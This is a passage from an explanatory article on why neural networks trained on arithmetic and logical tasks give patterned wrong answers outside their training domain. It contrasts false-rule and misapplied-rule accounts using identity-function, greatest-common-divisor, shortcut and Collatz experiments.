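# Out-of-domain application of learned arithmetic and logical patterns in neural networks

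## Two explanations of a wrong answer outside the training domain

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions. The set of inputs from which the trainers drew those examples is the network's training domain. All other inputs are out-of-domain or, in many papers, out-of-distribution. Researchers have trained neural networks on arithmetic since the early 1990s, and have repeatedly found that a network that is almost perfect on new problems of the kind it practised goes wrong on problems of a slightly different kind. The wrong answers often follow a pattern, and researchers disagree about what that pattern shows about what the network learned.

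In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on sums of two three-digit numbers and then gave it 1,349 + 2,705. The correct answer is 4,054, but the network answered 1,054, which is 349 + 705, the sum with the thousands digits dropped from both numbers.

One can say that the network learned a false rule. On this description its operation only resembles addition:

f(a, b) = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000),

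where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. For numbers below 1,000 this is the same thing as addition, so no training example could have counted against it. Or one can say that the network did learn addition and carried it out without a slip, on the wrong numbers. It added 349 and 705 because the 1 and the 2 in front never reached whatever part of it does the adding. The two descriptions give the same answer to this sum and to every other sum of two whole numbers, which is why the choice between them is harder than it looks.

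### The two explanations and their rivals

A false rule is one that gives the right answers on most or all of the training data but gives different answers from the rule the trainers intended elsewhere. Schoolchildren also learn false rules. A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets 45 for 52 − 17, but correctly answers every subtraction that needs no borrowing. Brown and Van Lehn based a theory of such "bugs" on a large catalogue of them, compiled from the subtraction work of thousands of students.

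A network misapplies a correct rule when it performs the intended operation on the wrong input, for the wrong number of steps, or where another convention holds. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, report a clear example of the wrong number of steps. They trained networks on a function computed with two loops, and in over 90% of the failures the networks did the arithmetic correctly but got the loop lengths wrong.

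There are two alternatives to explaining the wrong answer by a stable mistake. In the first, the network has the correct procedure and applies it to the right input, but occasionally makes an execution error at one step, like a slip of the pen. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue for an account of this kind for large language models, in which small inaccuracies add up over a long calculation until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong digit. In the second, the network has many heuristics rather than a single rule, whether correct or incorrect. These heuristics are partial rules, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", that each make some answers more likely for some inputs. The network appears able to add when enough of them agree on the right answer.

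Research on teaching classifies human errors in a similar way. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adapts a scheme designed for programming students. Its categories include slips in otherwise correct work, misconceptions, choosing the wrong procedure, missing knowledge, and failing to see how the parts of a problem interact. It has no category for a pupil who gets most sums right without a method, presumably because teachers seldom meet one, but this is a serious possibility with networks.

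The wrong answer 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705 is the sum of 349 and 705. The execution-error account explains this poorly, because a random failure is unlikely to drop both thousands digits and leave everything else intact. A set of partial rules that all concern the last three digits would produce 1,054, so the heuristic account fits better.

### What a trained network is

A neural network consists of units, each holding a number, and weighted connections between them. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, usually using back-propagation to calculate the shifts. It repeats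 this process until the trainers stop it. Nobody writes a rule for addition into the network, and its weights contain no text that could be read as its rule.

Most of the networks in the current debate are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, or units of text. A token may be one digit, as in the network of Xu and colleagues, or several digits, as in many large models. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every position, how much to draw on each of the other positions. To add two long numbers by the school method, for instance, the network must draw at each step on only one digit from each number and the carry. After the last layer, the transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token. The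 program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

A language model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. This resembles a pupil showing their work, but the essay *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, which grew out of a philosophy course on AI, points out that the steps are simply more output from the model and questions whether they show the process that led to the answer.

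Researchers usually score arithmetic by exact match, giving an answer 1 if it matches the correct answer character for character and 0 otherwise. This score doesn't distinguish one wrong answer from another, so 1,054 and 7 would both score 0 as answers to the sum above. To find a pattern in the errors, researchers have to look at the wrong answers themselves.

Experimenters also have to know what the network was trained on. They know this for a small network trained from scratch, because they made the training data, but they usually can't know it for a large language model. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason for working with small networks. An input that looks new to the experimenter may have appeared many times in a large model's training text.

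### Leaving well-covered ground

Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways, and a network that handles one kind of difference may fail at another. The most studied difference is size. *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (Fujisawa and Kanai, 2022) defines extrapolation in arithmetic as testing on numbers of N + 1 digits or more after training on numbers of N digits. Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. A larger number does not always make the input longer, because a network may receive each number as a single quantity.

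A problem may also fall outside the training domain because it uses familiar symbols in a new way. Fujisawa and Kanai mention addition with the values of the ten numerals randomly reassigned, which makes earlier practice with them of little help. Or the symbols may keep their values while the convention changes. For example, 10 + 11 is 21 in decimal and 101 in binary, so a perfect decimal adder gives a wrong answer if the question was in binary. Raju and Netrapalli found that all three language models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) did worse on binary addition than on decimal. Binary sums surely occur in the training text of such models, so binary is probably a less practised convention for them, not an entirely new one.

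Some inputs lie inside the training domain but are so rare that the network has almost never trained on them. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) trained networks on sums of up to ten random integers. The networks could work out −34 + 53 − 936 − 297 + 162 − 242 − 128, and they correctly answered 6 for 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. But they also answered 6 when there were seven ones, and gave other wrong answers for longer rows of ones. A sum of seven ones is within the training range in both size and length, but random sampling almost never produces it. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation. They guessed that the networks calculate partial sums and use the differences between the numbers to keep track of their position, which fails when the numbers are all the same. If so, the networks added correctly but missed one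 of the seven ones.

### The identity function

The dispute predates the transformer and began with a task even simpler than addition, the identity function f(x) = x. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained networks with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers learned to copy them, but one trained only on even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0, failed on odd ones. Given 1111111111, it returned 1111111110. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not help.

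The cause lies in the arithmetic of back-propagation. The change to the weight of a connection that leads into an output unit is

change = learning rate × (t − o) × o × (1 − o) × a,

where t is the target value of the output unit, o its actual value, and a the activity of the unit from which the connection comes. The same factor a appears in the changes to weights that lead out of the input units. For the last input unit it was 0 in every training example, so the weights from that unit never moved from their random starting values. The formula also contains nothing about any other output unit. What the network learned about copying the first nine digits therefore could not pass to the tenth, whose target was 0 every time.

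In a follow-up, Marcus first trained a network to copy both even and odd numbers, so that it had experience with every unit. He then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers only. The network did not extend reversal to odd numbers, so practice with a digit in the copying task had not carried over to the reversal task.

In informal tests, Marcus found that adults who saw a table of even numbers copied onto themselves, unlike the network, consistently expected 11111 to yield 11111. He took this as evidence that the mind works with variables, placeholders that treat every value alike, and that networks of this type do not. But the network's answer fits the training data perfectly, and in Marcus's words it is not "wrong" in any absolute sense. The rule "if x is even, f(x) = x; otherwise f(x) = x − 1" agrees with every example and describes what the network did, and so does the rule of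 copying every digit except the last, which is always set to 0.

The sum 1,349 + 2,705 has the same structure, because Xu and colleagues padded their three-digit numbers with zeros, so the thousands place was always 0 during training. Marcus's argument does not apply directly to a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position, but the failure is similar. Transformers also don't automatically learn to copy. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports that a single-layer transformer had learned only how common each token was after 20,000 training steps on a copying task.

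Many readers found the even-odd task unfair, and Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues showed in *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) that it can be solved easily. Their plain linear network, which used five-digit numbers, failed as Marcus's had, but each of four separate changes brought the error on odd numbers close to zero. One change swapped the codes for the digits 0 and 1, so that the last unit was always active in training and its weight was trained. Another kept the normal coding but constrained the weights so that the output preserved all the information in the input. A third applied one small set of weights at successive positions along the digits, and a fourth converted the digits into a single number before training.

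All four networks copy odd numbers, but they have learned different things. The swapped coding fails if two or more digits are constant in training. The sliding weights would work for numbers of any length, and the conversion to a single number would work for numbers of any size. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a question about variation absent from the training data has no unique, well-defined answer. The network's response depends on its design and on how its inputs are coded. Consistent with this, *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) showed analytically that a network cannot extend identity to new symbols if each symbol has its own unit, but can partly do so if each symbol is spread over shared units.

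Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, tested the identity function on quantities instead of digits. Each network received a number in a single unit and had to return it. They trained 100 networks for each activation function on numbers from −5 to 5 and tested them on numbers from −20 to 20. The networks did well inside the training range, but the error rose steeply on both sides of it for every nonlinear activation function. Many of these networks could in theory represent the identity function exactly.

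A second test, on the integers from −1,000 to 1,000, shows how the networks failed. A network that always answered 0 would be off by about 500 on average. One that copied numbers correctly from −5 to 5, then answered 5 for anything larger and −5 for anything smaller, would be off by about 495. Networks using the five activation functions with both an upper and a lower limit were off by 493 to 496. Those using ReLU, which is flat below zero and a straight line above it, were off by 84. Linear networks were off by less than 0.0001. Trask and colleagues interpret the failures as memorization, but output that is correct up to the edge of the training range and constant beyond it is more orderly than that word suggests.

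The perfect score of the straight-line networks also calls for some caution. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, had already observed that a network with one linear unit per quantity can represent only functions of the form f(x) = mx + b. Two examples are enough to determine m and b. Such a network gets the millionth number right because its design rules out any other kind of function.

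Trask and colleagues also trained an agent in a small grid world to step onto a red square at an exact time, given as a number between 5 and 12. When given a later time, the standard version of the agent arrived at 12. Either it had learned the false rule "arrive at the given time or at 12, whichever is earlier", or it had learned to arrive at the given time but treated every number above 12 as 12.

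### Larger numbers and more numbers

By 2019 researchers had turned to networks that read whole questions as text. Saxton and colleagues generated two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics, then tested networks separately on questions of the same difficulty and on harder ones. Their best network, a transformer, correctly answered 76% of the questions of the same difficulty and 50% of the harder ones.

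The averages combine very different results. The models did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than any in training, but failed completely at adding more numbers together than they had in training. Someone who adds one number at a time and keeps a running total can handle an extra number by repeating the same step. Saxton and colleagues suspected that their models had instead learned to add all the numbers in parallel, a method that doesn't obviously extend to additional numbers.

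Other results from the same models suggest that they rely on heuristics. The transformer scored 90% or more on questions that mixed addition with subtraction and on those that mixed multiplication with division. Its score fell to around 50% when one expression combined all four operations with brackets, which required it to work out intermediate values. One trained transformer answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but answered 69 when the full stop was removed. It is hard to think of a rule about multiplication, even a false one, that would explain the 69.

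### Why the diagnosis matters

Suppose the three-digit adder is next given 1,349 + 2,706. If it has a false rule, or applies the correct one to truncated numbers, it will answer 1,055. If 1,054 was an execution error, it will most likely answer 4,055. If the network runs on heuristics, the answer depends largely on which of them cover the new digits, and could well be a mixture such as 3,055.

The two explanations also call for different repairs. If the model relies on heuristics, extra examples may only extend those heuristics to the cases the examples contain. Extra examples may not address execution errors either, since the model already has the correct procedure and needs to carry out its steps more reliably. Raju and Netrapalli improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiplication just by changing the prompt to have the model label each digit with its place.

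A false rule and a misapplied correct one are harder to tell apart, because they give the same answer to every sum. They may still lead to different results when the network does another task with the same numbers. For example, a network might learn to add three-digit numbers and to say which of two is larger, then drop the thousands digit in both tasks when given four-digit numbers. Its trainers could teach it to compare four-digit numbers without giving it any more training in addition. If the fault is in how the network reads numbers, its sums may well improve too. If the addition rule itself is false, its sums should stay the same until it is trained on examples of four-digit addition.

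## The view that the network has learned a false rule

Training scores a network's answers only on the training examples. The weights can keep changing after the network gets all of those examples right, and sometimes this produces a better rule, but mistakes on other inputs never influence the changes. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of sums, and the one the trainers intend is often not the easiest for a network to represent. On this view, a network that gives a wrong answer outside the training domain is still applying the rule it learned, rather than malfunctioning. That rule agrees with arithmetic on the training examples but not on all other inputs.

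If the network has learned a false rule, someone who finds that rule should be able to predict each wrong answer the network will give. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, came close to doing this for an entire task.

### Greatest common divisors from the last digits

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 8 and 12, it is 4. Charton trained four-layer transformers on pairs of numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, each written as a string of digits in some base B. A program generated new pairs throughout training. There are 10¹² possible pairs, so a test pair was almost always new to the network, but it came from the same range as the training pairs.

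Some divisors are much more common than others. The probability that two random whole numbers have the greatest common divisor k is

P(k) = 6 / (π²k²),

which is 61% for k = 1, 15% for k = 2, 6.8% for k = 3 and 0.27% for k = 15. Charton therefore used two tests, one with random pairs and one with about 1,000 pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100.

In base 10 the best network was right on 84.7% of the random pairs. On the balanced test it got only 13 of the 100 divisors right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. These are all products of twos and fives. The wrong answers were just as regular, and three rules describe nearly all of the output:

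1. The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same greatest common divisor.
2. The answers it gets right are products of the primes that divide the base.
3. For any other divisor k, it answers with the largest of its correct answers that divides k.

The greatest common divisor of 45 and 60 is 15, but the network answers 5. In base 10, the last digit of a number shows whether 2, 5 or 10 divides it, the last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does, and the last four show whether 16 does. The numbers 45 and 60 end in 5 and 0, so 5 divides both. But 45 is odd, so no even number divides both, and 25 divides neither. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits, so the last few don't show it. For the same reason, the network answers 1 for pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3, 7 or 21.

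This false rule also accounts for the overall score. Adding up P(k) for the thirteen correct divisors gives 84.3%, almost exactly the measured accuracy.

Which greatest common divisors the networks got right depended on the base in which the numbers were written, although the base does not affect the correct answer. In base 2, a network could find powers of two by counting the zeros at the end of each number, but it answered 1 instead of 7 for 7 and 14, which are 111 and 1110 in binary. In base 31, a prime, the networks were right only when the divisor was 1 or 31. Their accuracy was 61.3%, barely above the 60.8% that a program would score by always answering 1. In base 420, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, accuracy reached 96.8% and the networks got 38 divisors right. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 weights scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%, so the small networks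 did not fail for lack of capacity.

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, found a similar substitution in a different task. The networks had to classify numbers as squarefree or not. A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it (10 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it). The networks received the remainders left when the number is divided by each of the first 100 primes, which make it hard to tell whether 4 or 9 divides it. They were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% for always answering "squarefree". A network that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 reached 70.1%. It could do nearly as well because 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones are, so guessing from whether the number is odd or even is right 70.3% of the time. Lowry-Duda notes that looking for an algorithm that computes the function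 was misleading, because the networks were only predicting it.

The errors of Charton's networks fall inside the training domain, unlike those of the three-digit adder, which dropped the thousands digits of four-digit numbers. About 15% of the training pairs contradicted the base-10 network's rule. One training pair in fifteen had a greatest common divisor of 3, and the network got those pairs wrong every time. The false rule persisted because it was right on the common cases and the remaining ones were hard to learn.

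Charton tested this by changing how often different cases appeared in the training data. In the original data, 90% of the numbers were above 100,000. When one-digit numbers became as common as six-digit numbers, the base-10 network went from 13 correct divisors to 48. When large divisors also became more common, with P(k) proportional to 1/k, it reached 65, and networks with some large bases reached 91. After the first change, the remaining mistakes still followed the pattern. In base 1,024, for example, the network answered 1 for every prime from 29 to 97, 7 for 49 and 27 for 81.

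### Why a simpler rule can win

Many researchers explain such results by simplicity bias, the tendency of training to arrive at simple functions when several fit the data. The explanation needs a measure of simplicity. For a function f of n binary digits, or bits, one common measure is sensitivity,

I[f] = sum over i of Pr( f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ),

where x is a random input. A function that seldom changes when one bit changes has low sensitivity and counts as simple.

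Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, used this measure to study transformers trained on noisy inputs. They flipped some input bits at random but kept the original input's label. The networks learned a few special functions despite the noise, including the majority vote of an odd number of bits. They typically failed to learn randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on new noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

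A network can learn the best rule for its noisy training data and still be wrong on clean inputs. Let the intended function be 1 only for the input 111 and 0 otherwise, and let each input bit flip with probability 1/4 before the network sees it. If the network sees 111, the probability that the original was also 111 is (3/4)³, or 42%, so the best answer is 0, as it is for every other input. The best rule for the noisy data is therefore "always 0", which has a sensitivity of 0, while the intended function has a sensitivity of 0.75. A network that learns this rule will be wrong about 111 when the noise is removed.

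Peters and colleagues argue that the transformers failed because they are biased toward simple rules, and the best rule for noisy data is usually simpler than the true one. But LSTMs, an older type of network with less of this bias, also failed, so removing the bias would not be enough to produce the right rule.

A more general argument comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. It uses the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which is to choose, among the rules that fit the data, the one that takes the fewest bits to state. Fix a code that assigns each rule f a length |f| in bits. An MDL learner looks at n training examples and returns the shortest rule that agrees with all of them. Let f* be the intended rule. If the examples are independent draws from a distribution D, then with probability at least 1 − δ

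error ≤ ( |f*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n,

where the error is the probability that the learner's rule disagrees with f* on a new input from D.

The proof is a counting argument. A rule that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs agrees with all n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). There are at most 2ᵏ rules of length k, so few rules are short, and the examples will probably rule out every short rule with a high error rate. The learner's rule is short because f* fits the data and the learner returns nothing longer than f*. For an intended rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is at most 0.7% with 99% probability.

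The guarantee covers only inputs from D. An input that D never produces contributes nothing to the error, whatever the learner's rule does with it. If D consists of three-digit sums, the rule that drops the thousands digits has an error of exactly 0 and satisfies the bound perfectly. More three-digit sums would tighten the bound without changing the answer to 1,349 + 2,705. (Kripke's invented operation "quus", which equals addition only when both numbers are below 57, exploits the same gap.)

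The preference for short rules can even favor a rule other than the intended one. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule, f*, on all the training inputs but is shorter. Their simplest example is accepting strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training data contain every binary string of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 should be accepted, so the rule "accept only 01 and 0011" makes no mistakes on them. This rule can take fewer bits to state than one that checks the order of the digits and compares the two counts. An MDL learner would then choose the shorter rule and wrongly reject 000111.

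However, real training may not work like an MDL learner. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of string, with a's and b's instead of zeros and ones, in networks that predict the next symbol. They started from a network that solved the task perfectly and let a search program modify it. When the program minimized the bits needed for the network plus the bits needed for the data, it kept a network of the original length, 139 bits. When it instead used the L2 penalty, a common alternative that penalizes large weights, it ended with a 600-bit network that encoded the training strings in slightly fewer bits than the perfect one but was 11.4% worse than the optimum on the test strings. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024)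 had already found that, for one simple language, the correct solution is an optimum under MDL but not under the usual training objectives.

Here the correct rule was short, but the usual objectives led to longer rules that fitted accidents of the sample. So a false rule can be too complicated as well as too simple. The two results are compatible because a list grows with the number of different strings in the data, whereas the counting rule stays the same length.

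Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a prediction about when a learner should change rules. They give each rule a total cost of L + N × d bits, where L is the length of the rule, N the number of examples and d the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

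N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (d_simple − d_complex).

They tested this on images of handwritten digits in which colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the label. The networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. Across all configurations, including some with other clues, the predicted and observed points at which reliance changed had a correlation of 0.976.

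Although the task was not arithmetic, the formula helps distinguish the cases in this section. Charton's last-digit rule makes errors on the training data, so its d_simple is above zero and enough data could in principle make a better rule worthwhile. The adder's false rule makes no errors on its training data, so its d_simple is zero and no number of three-digit sums would favour a longer rule.

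### Shortcuts in written calculations

Yang and colleagues argue that chain of thought can encourage shortcuts, even though it makes a model write out each step, because every earlier step remains visible and can be used in a shortcut. They compare this approach with a recursive model, which opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back.

To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, which becomes 6, and adds 1 to get 7. When a chain-of-thought model writes the final answer, its context includes the 4, the 6 and all the other earlier text, while the recursive model's context contains only the last subproblem, adding 6 and 1.

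If the final number in every training example happened to bring the result back to the first intermediate value, a model that simply copied that value would make no mistakes in training. In add(square(double(2)), 8), for instance, the first intermediate value is 4, and 6 + 8 is 14, which becomes 4. If the 8 changed to a 1, the model would answer 4 instead of 7. The recursive model can't learn to copy the 4 because the 4 is not in its input.

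Chain of thought can still represent the right method. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can reconstruct the isolated subproblem from the full text and then do what the recursive model does, using only a constant factor more weights, so its guarantee for familiar kinds of input is almost as good. They also prove that if a rule that reads the full text fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only isolated subproblems, it must answer some subproblem correctly inside a training text but wrongly when the same subproblem stands alone. Otherwise it would also fit the data when given only isolated subproblems, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

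The experiments used six-layer transformers with about 10 million weights. The chain-of-thought and recursive models trained on the same expressions, limited in one experiment to calculations of at most 595 tokens. Both were at least 99.6% accurate up to that length. On calculations up to a quarter longer, the chain-of-thought model fell to 79.0% and the recursive model scored 99.3%. Between 1.5 and 2 times the limit, accuracy was 14.2% for the chain-of-thought model and 99.6% for the recursive model. Beyond five times the limit, it was 9.7% and 76.4%. Part of the recursive model's decline came from single subproblems that were longer than any in training.

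The length results are weak evidence of a shortcut. These transformers have a separate trained list of numbers for each position, and positions far beyond 595 probably received little or no training in the chain-of-thought model. That alone could cause the collapse, much as Marcus's network failed on a digit whose input unit had never been active. Yang and colleagues accept that the length results do not identify what the model learned, so they also planted shortcuts. In each of six constructions, some feature of the full text matched the answer throughout training but was unavailable to the recursive model, and in the test that feature no longer matched the answer. The table gives percentages, each based on 300 expressions.

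| Planted shortcut | Chain of thought, match intact | Chain of thought, match broken | Chain-of-thought answers that follow the shortcut | Recursive model, match broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned deep in the calculation | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Hidden intermediate number | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
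| Sum of the positions of inner results equal to 0 | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Odd or even position of the final answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

In the first five rows the answer is a digit, so random mistakes would match the shortcut only about one time in ten. The rates of 70% to 99% are strong evidence that the models had learned the planted rules. In the last row there are only two possible answers, and the shortcut always gave the wrong one in the test, so every error matches the shortcut. The evidence there is that accuracy fell to 9.7%, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

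The planted shortcuts show that a network will learn a false rule when one fits the training data perfectly. They don't show how often ordinary arithmetic data contain such a rule. They also fit the MDL explanation less well than the general finding does. In the fifth row, the intended last step is to add two digits. Adding up the positions of all the zeros hardly seems a shorter rule, yet the model followed it 70% of the time. The rule that gradient-based training finds most easily may not be the one that takes the fewest bits to state.

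### A false rule or an unfinished one?

A critic could say that Charton's networks had partly learned the right rule rather than learned a false one. Their learning curves support this. In base 30, one network started with 17 correct divisors. It added 25, 50, 75 and 100 around epoch 50 (each epoch is 300,000 examples), then 8, 24, 40 and 72 around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 at epoch 660. Each step added one new prime power and some of its multiples, and every addition was correct.

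Networks using large bases later learned primes that do not divide the base. One network in base 1,000 predicted 13 divisors correctly after 84 epochs, then seemed to stop improving for about 100 more. Its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 jumped from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193, and by epoch 220 it predicted 22 divisors correctly. Charton compares this to a sieve, in which each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into multiples and non-multiples.

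How far a network gets depends on how often it sees each example, as well as on the length of training. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained networks on the same task in base 1,000 with about one billion examples each, counting repeats. Networks that almost never saw the same example twice reached 27 correct divisors on average, while networks that saw 25 million examples about 42 times each reached 62. The data came from the same distribution and the second group had far fewer distinct examples, so the second group cannot have done better because its data ruled out more rules. The rule with 27 divisors was the result of one way of training, and networks could learn a rule with more correct divisors from the same kind of data.

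Still, the false rule predicts that a pair with the greatest common divisor 15 will get the answer 5 and a pair with 21 the answer 1, while "unfinished learning" predicts only that errors will become fewer. "Unfinished learning" also assumes that more training would lead to the right rule. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder and repeats, and it works for numbers of any size without a list of primes. Charton's networks instead learn one prime at a time. Longer training would make their list longer, and might eventually cover every divisor that matters below one million, but they would still have to learn each larger prime separately.

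A network can also be partway through learning without following any rule that one could write down. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit of the sum first and the units digit last, the reverse of the school method. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits. Networks ten times larger learned the digits in the same order.

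In another task, the networks had to identify the larger of two four-digit numbers. They first learned to compare numbers that differ only in the thousands digit, then got worse at it around training step 200, when they were learning to answer "equal" from matching digits, and later recovered. Interference between two partly learned skills explains this temporary decline better than a false rule about comparison does. Networks trained to sort numbers sometimes mixed the digits of two inputs, for example turning 9,312 and 4,661 into 9,311 and 4,662. These errors occurred in 6.6% of tests in which comparisons at two digit positions gave opposite results and 3.6% of tests in which they gave the same result.

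The false-rule view therefore fits Charton's networks better than those of Zhao and colleagues. It fits the three-digit adder best, because nothing in the adder's training data could correct it further.

One of Charton's experiments counts against the idea that the network has learned to take the largest common divisor but applies this correct operation to an incomplete list, an interpretation his three rules allow. Charton made every divisor from 1 to 100 equally common in the training data and trained base-10 networks again. At epoch 266, one network answered 1 for all pairs whose greatest common divisor shares no factor with 10, such as 1, 3, 7 or 9. One epoch later it answered 19 for about half of those pairs and 11 for most of the rest, then 73 for all of them, then 7, then 13. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch, although it still sorted the pairs into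 the same groups.

The network seems to sort pairs into groups by their last digits and give each group its most common answer in training. If it instead chose the largest common divisor from a list, it could not answer 73 for a pair whose only common divisors are 1 and 3. With the original data, the most common answer in a group is also the largest common divisor that can be determined from the last digits. When the divisors are equally common in training, no answer in the group is better than another, and the network's answer shifts among them.

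## The view that the network misapplies a correct rule

Some networks give wrong answers that look like the results of correct arithmetic, and some researchers explain these errors as correct rules misapplied. Similarly, a bank clerk who converts money at yesterday's exchange rate multiplies correctly but hands over the wrong amount. It was hard to find a correct operation in the errors of Charton's greatest-common-divisor networks, because they gave the same fixed answer to every input in a group.

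If the network misapplies a correct rule, its wrong answer should be the right answer to a neighbouring question. For example, the three-digit adder's 1,054 is the right answer to 349 + 705. When language models add very long numbers, they sometimes shift one number relative to the other, which *AI-rithmetic* (2026) calls a misalignment error. The first digits of the answer then match the sum of the shifted numbers. Charton and Narayanan studied a function for which the neighbouring questions are easy to list.

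### A function with two loops

The function comes from the Collatz sequence, which starts from any positive whole number and follows two instructions. If the number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it, add 1 and halve the result. Collatz conjectured in 1937 that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Charton and Narayanan's networks had to predict the result of one stretch of this sequence, the "long Collatz step", which starts from an odd number n and consists of two loops:

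1. Replace the number by (3n + 1)/2, and repeat until the result is even. This takes k up-steps.
2. Halve the number, and repeat until the result is odd. This takes k′ halvings.

Each up-step multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, because (3n + 1)/2 + 1 = (3/2)(n + 1). The result of the whole long step is therefore

κ(n) = ( (3/2)ᵏ (n + 1) − 1 ) / 2^k′.

For n = 53, one up-step gives (159 + 1)/2 = 80. Four halvings then give 40, 20, 10 and 5, so k = 1, k′ = 4 and the answer is 5. Suppose a network has learned to halve at most three times after a single up-step. It will stop at 10, exactly twice the correct answer. (The number 53 only illustrates the pattern. The networks worked with random odd numbers up to 10¹², nearly all of them far larger.)

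Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both loop lengths, k and k′. The number of up-steps, k, is the number of ones at the end. For example, 53 is 110101 in binary, which ends in a single 1, so k = 1. When k = 1, k′ is one less than the number of consecutive digits, counting from the right, that match the alternating pattern …010101. For 53, five digits match, so k′ = 4.

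Long loops are rare. Half of all odd numbers need one up-step, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on. The number of halvings follows the same proportions, independently of the number of up-steps, so a pair of lengths (k, k′) occurs with probability 1/2^(k + k′).

### The order in which networks learn the loops

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random examples each. They tested each network on 100,000 random numbers from the same range and counted only exact answers as correct. Accuracy was 99.7% for bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% for base 11 and 25% for base 3.

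The networks' accuracy rose in sudden jumps, and the levels between the jumps were the same in every base. The base-11 network was over 95% accurate on numbers whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011 and under 1% accurate on all others. Those endings belong to the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 1), which make up 25% and 12.5% of odd numbers. The jumps and shared levels arose because every network learned the pairs in roughly the same order, from short loops to long ones.

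| Accuracy level | Pairs (k, k′) added at this level | Some bases that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 37.5% | (2, 1) | 11 |
| 56.25% | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 5, 13, 19 |
| 71.9% | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 21, 27, 31 |

The networks' results even matched on individual numbers. The base-15 and base-17 networks, both about 81% accurate, were both right or both wrong on 98% of the test numbers. The base mostly determined how far a network progressed through the same course of learning, whereas in the greatest-common-divisor task it determined which answers a network could learn.

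Networks using odd bases had some success, which is surprising because the last digit of a number in base 27 does not show whether the number is odd, let alone how it ends in binary. A network has to combine all the digits, and Charton and Narayanan don't know how it does so. When they trained similar networks only to convert numbers from odd bases into bases such as 2 or 24, accuracy stayed below 0.2%.

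### Answers that are exactly twice too large

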